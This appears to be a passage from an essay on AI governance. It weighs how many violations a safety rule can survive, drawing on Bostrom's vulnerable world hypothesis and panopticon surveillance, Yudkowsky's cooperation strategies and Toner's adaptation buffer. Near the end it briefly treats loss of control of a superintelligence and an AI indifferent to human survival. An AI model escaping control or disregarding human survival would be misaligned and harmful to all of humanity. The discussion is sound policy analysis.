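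Honest disagreement can also lead to an unsafe release, through what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 laboratories that all want to benefit the world each have a copy of the same model and must judge whether it is safe to publish. If 19 correctly decide that it isn't and one mistakenly decides that it is, that one will publish the model, so the most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for everyone.

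Publishing a model also raises N. Perhaps 20 laboratories have a dangerous ability before publication, and a million people might have it afterwards. If laboratories publish freely, deterring 90 per cent of the individual violators still leaves a 63 per cent chance of misuse each year, by the figures in the table. If a rule keeps each laboratory's chance of publishing at 1 per cent, the chance that the million people get the ability is only 18 per cent. In this example, restraining 20 laboratories protects people better than deterring a million individuals, at least until someone else can cheaply build a model with the same ability.

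### How many people have to cooperate

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies for reducing risk by how much cooperation they need. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses to cooperate. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments. A local strategy needs only one team with enough talent, money and determination. Speeding up a useful technology usually takes a local strategy, while slowing down a dangerous one usually takes a majoritarian strategy. Halting a technology tends to require unanimity, which Yudkowsky considered impossible to get.

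Safety laws are a majoritarian strategy. They could require researchers to report how they keep their systems safe, or penalise those whose systems do damage. Yudkowsky accepted that such laws would not prevent every mistake, but thought they might be enough if no single unsafe AI could cause a global catastrophe. Whether one could depends on the nature of AI, which legislators can't change.

Yudkowsky expected the outcome to depend on the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. A local strategy could then work, because one careful team would have to succeed only once. But the task would be extremely difficult, and the team would have to finish before anyone less careful did. A safety rule could help by slowing the others down, even if it couldn't stop them forever.

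In the worst case, a single AI could destroy humanity and no safe AI could prevent people from building more of them. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs has to turn up eventually. He thought this case was unlikely.

Yudkowsky now says that only an international treaty shutting AI down would count as political success, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. That looks like the unanimous strategy that the 2008 chapter dismissed. It is somewhat less hopeless as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, because a treaty then mainly needs the cooperation of the states and companies that own large clusters. Once a home computer is enough for such training, the treaty would depend on millions of people, and the 2008 objection would apply in full.

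### The vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

The main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical case in which building a nuclear bomb took only glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could close its physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method and some people would hide the materials. A few hundred people, each with their own reasons, could then destroy civilisation by destroying one city each.

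Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no global authority can reliably settle disputes between states, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

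Whether a technology makes the world vulnerable depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. If the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, the world could survive several violations, and most cities would probably remain. If it were a virus that kills billions after a single release, the world could not survive even one violation, and some group would probably devastate civilisation within a few years.

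Reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction helps little. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut this type of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilisation. It might be one, ten, a hundred or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is only 0.3 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. If the possibilities span three steps, halving prevents catastrophe in a tenth of the cases, and if they span six, in a twentieth. By the same reasoning, a rule that stopped 90 per cent of attackers would cut the risk by between 17 and 33 per cent.

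Ordinary enforcement works better against damage that accumulates slowly. Bostrom's example is a much more severe version of global warming. Dangerous emissions would take years to build up, so the state could punish polluters afterwards instead of stopping every one in advance, and it would not matter if a few got away.

### Surveillance as the price of full compliance

If the ingredients of a catastrophe are widely available and attackers don't fear punishment, the authorities have to catch the attackers while they are preparing. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

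Bostrom's proposed remedy is much stronger global governance combined with "preventive policing", which in its most intensive form would be a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI systems would interpret the recordings in real time. If the wearer acted suspiciously, a human officer would look at the video and could call the wearer or send the police. Such a system could enforce a rule against private programming without breaking encryption, because the cameras would show what people typed and what was on their screens.

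Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about how cheap cameras, data storage and AI may become, so the calculation shows only that money might not be the main obstacle. Bostrom thinks the system could even pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

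The more serious objections are about abuse, error and lock-in, and Bostrom raises several of them. A dictator could use the system to crush any rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to punish unpopular beliefs. People who knew they were always being recorded might stop saying anything controversial. The system would also have to cover every country, because an attacker could work from any that refused. A global authority strong enough to compel them all could fall into the wrong hands and might then never allow anyone to try a different kind of government.

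Even very accurate detection would flag many innocent people. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, that would be eight million people, or 1,000 for every genuine plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

The system would also miss people. If it caught 99.9 per cent of 8,000 plotters, eight would escape, and one might be enough. To keep the chance of any escape below 1 per cent, it could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000. Near-total surveillance could therefore destroy everyone's privacy and still fail to prevent the danger meant to justify it. It might also create new enemies by angering otherwise harmless people.

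Because such a system would take years to build, Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who took power. One possible safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to agree before the system could operate.

Bostrom does not conclude that governments should build it, only that vulnerability is one reason for more surveillance, which people would have to weigh against opposing reasons. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote, but its writer conceded in a discussion of the essay that this wording was sloppy.

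In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen is reluctant to accept this remedy and suspects there are alternatives. He asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning a system that detects catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much freedom as people have today. The guarantees would be mathematical where possible and institutional elsewhere. He observes that Apple knows far more about its customers than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet does much less harm with the information. The comparison is weak support, because Apple can't imprison anyone. Nielsen doesn't offer a design, but argues that surveillance could be improved because most systems have had little outside oversight.

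Scher gives a similar warning about verifying a ban on frontier AI research, a much narrower task. Without safeguards, governments could misuse the verification tools to repress political opponents, suppress legitimate research or surveil people far more than the ban required. Whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk, but some other methods would need extremely careful design. Verification would at least focus on tens of thousands of researchers instead of eight billion people, but only while the necessary skills are rare and most of the research is done by people rather than AI systems.

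### When delay is enough

A rule doesn't need full compliance forever if defenders can use the time it gains. Toner distinguishes rules that follow the frontier from rules that try to keep a fixed ability from people who would misuse it. A rule about the frontier can always apply to the largest computing clusters. A rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover more people every year because the cost of reaching that ability keeps falling. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

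Toner's alternative is to build defences during the adaptation buffer, the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can do so by predicting dangerous abilities earlier. Hospitals and power companies could use the time to improve their computer security, and health authorities could stockpile masks and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling which AI systems people develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urge societies to reduce the harm expected once an ability has spread.

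A simple example shows how much a delay can help. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build, and the chance of a successful attack is 2 per cent a month from when the ability becomes widely available until the defence is ready.

| Length of the buffer | Months without a defence | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 38% |
| 4 months | 20 | 33% |
| 16 months | 8 | 15% |
| 24 months | 0 | None |

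Adding a year to a four-month buffer cuts the risk by more than half, even if nobody obeys the rule after that. The calculation assumes the defence works and people start building it at once. If no defence is possible, delay only postpones the attack. Bostrom says even a month's delay can matter in some cases, but that delay alone can't solve a problem where attackers have a permanent advantage.

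### How long the buffer is now

In 2025 Toner wrote that openly available models trailed the frontier by months or years. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put the gap at a few months at most. Scher thinks open-source developers are perhaps several months behind in their methods. These are informed judgements, not measurements, but they are consistent with Kimi K3's scores, which are close to those of the best closed models on many tests.

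Developers can fix many software flaws within a few months, but users don't always install the fixes in that time, as WannaCry showed. Most defences against a new disease take longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval.

The buffer can be longer than the gap between public models. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a model months before release and warns the people who need to prepare, the buffer starts with the warning. It can also be much shorter. Toner warns that someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation far better at hacking, which might leave no buffer at all.

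Governments may also waste the time that a delay gives them. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that building resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together and many organisations to change their habits, none of which the US government does well. Restricting a few companies looks easier because the president can sometimes do it alone. They warn that if a country relied on restrictions and neglected its defences, a single breakthrough that made training cheap could do more damage than if the ability had spread gradually. This is a good reason to build defences during a delay, but it doesn't count against delaying.

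Toner limits the argument to people misusing AI. Societies have often adapted to dangerous tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, and Toner is much less confident that they could adapt to such machines.

### Which harms can tolerate violations

The table sorts some possible AI harms by how many violations a rule could tolerate.

| Harm | How it grows | Violations a rule could tolerate |
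|---|---|---|
| Fraud and spam | Adds up victim by victim | Many |
| Cyberattacks | Mostly adds up, but one attack can spread through shared software | Some |
| Banned research on more powerful AI | Accumulates until someone reaches a dangerous ability | Some, if progress stays slow |
| Publishing the weights of a dangerous model | One release gives the ability to everyone | Almost none |
| A pandemic that AI helped someone start | One release of the virus could kill millions | Perhaps none |
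| Losing control of a superintelligence | One system could be enough | None |

A ban on AI research could work for years despite violations, because its success depends at first on how fast the remaining researchers make progress. Scher guesses that a ban would leave 1 to 10 per cent of the present research effort, so violations would be certain. If there are 20,000 researchers now, that is equivalent to 200 to 2,000 of them carrying on full-time. A single violation could defeat the ban only when one of them gets close to superintelligence.

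A rule can also be valuable when people violate it on a large scale and the weapons are terrible. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the Biological Weapons Convention probably greatly reduced the effect of biological weapons on world affairs despite the huge Soviet programme, partly because scientists could not admit to working on them. But the Soviet government had strong reasons not to start a pandemic that might reach its own people. A small group that wanted mass death would not have those reasons, so the convention's record is more reassuring about states than about terrorists.

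Many people agree that the pandemic row describes a real danger. Toner, who opposes long-term nonproliferation, accepts that terrorists would try to misuse sufficiently capable AI and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. People disagree mostly about what to do and how much of the work a model could do for someone without laboratory skills.

People disagree much more about superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a powerful AI could be catastrophic without being hostile, if it were indifferent to human survival. If so, the relevant violators include careless or hurried developers, who far outnumber people who want to destroy the world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to behave like earlier technologies, whose harms societies have usually been able to contain and repair. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review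 of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, treats the matter as undecided.

Evidence may not show in time how many violations a safety rule can survive. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so one hot enough spark, with a little oxygen, might set the whole surface alight. Until the inhabitants understood the chemistry, they could learn almost nothing about the danger from their long record of safety.

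Legislators therefore have to choose rules without knowing which of the dangers in the table are real, and some mistaken rules do more harm than others. If superintelligence turns out to be harmless, requiring 20 laboratories to test their models will have wasted some money and time, whereas putting a camera on everyone will have taken away their privacy, perhaps permanently.
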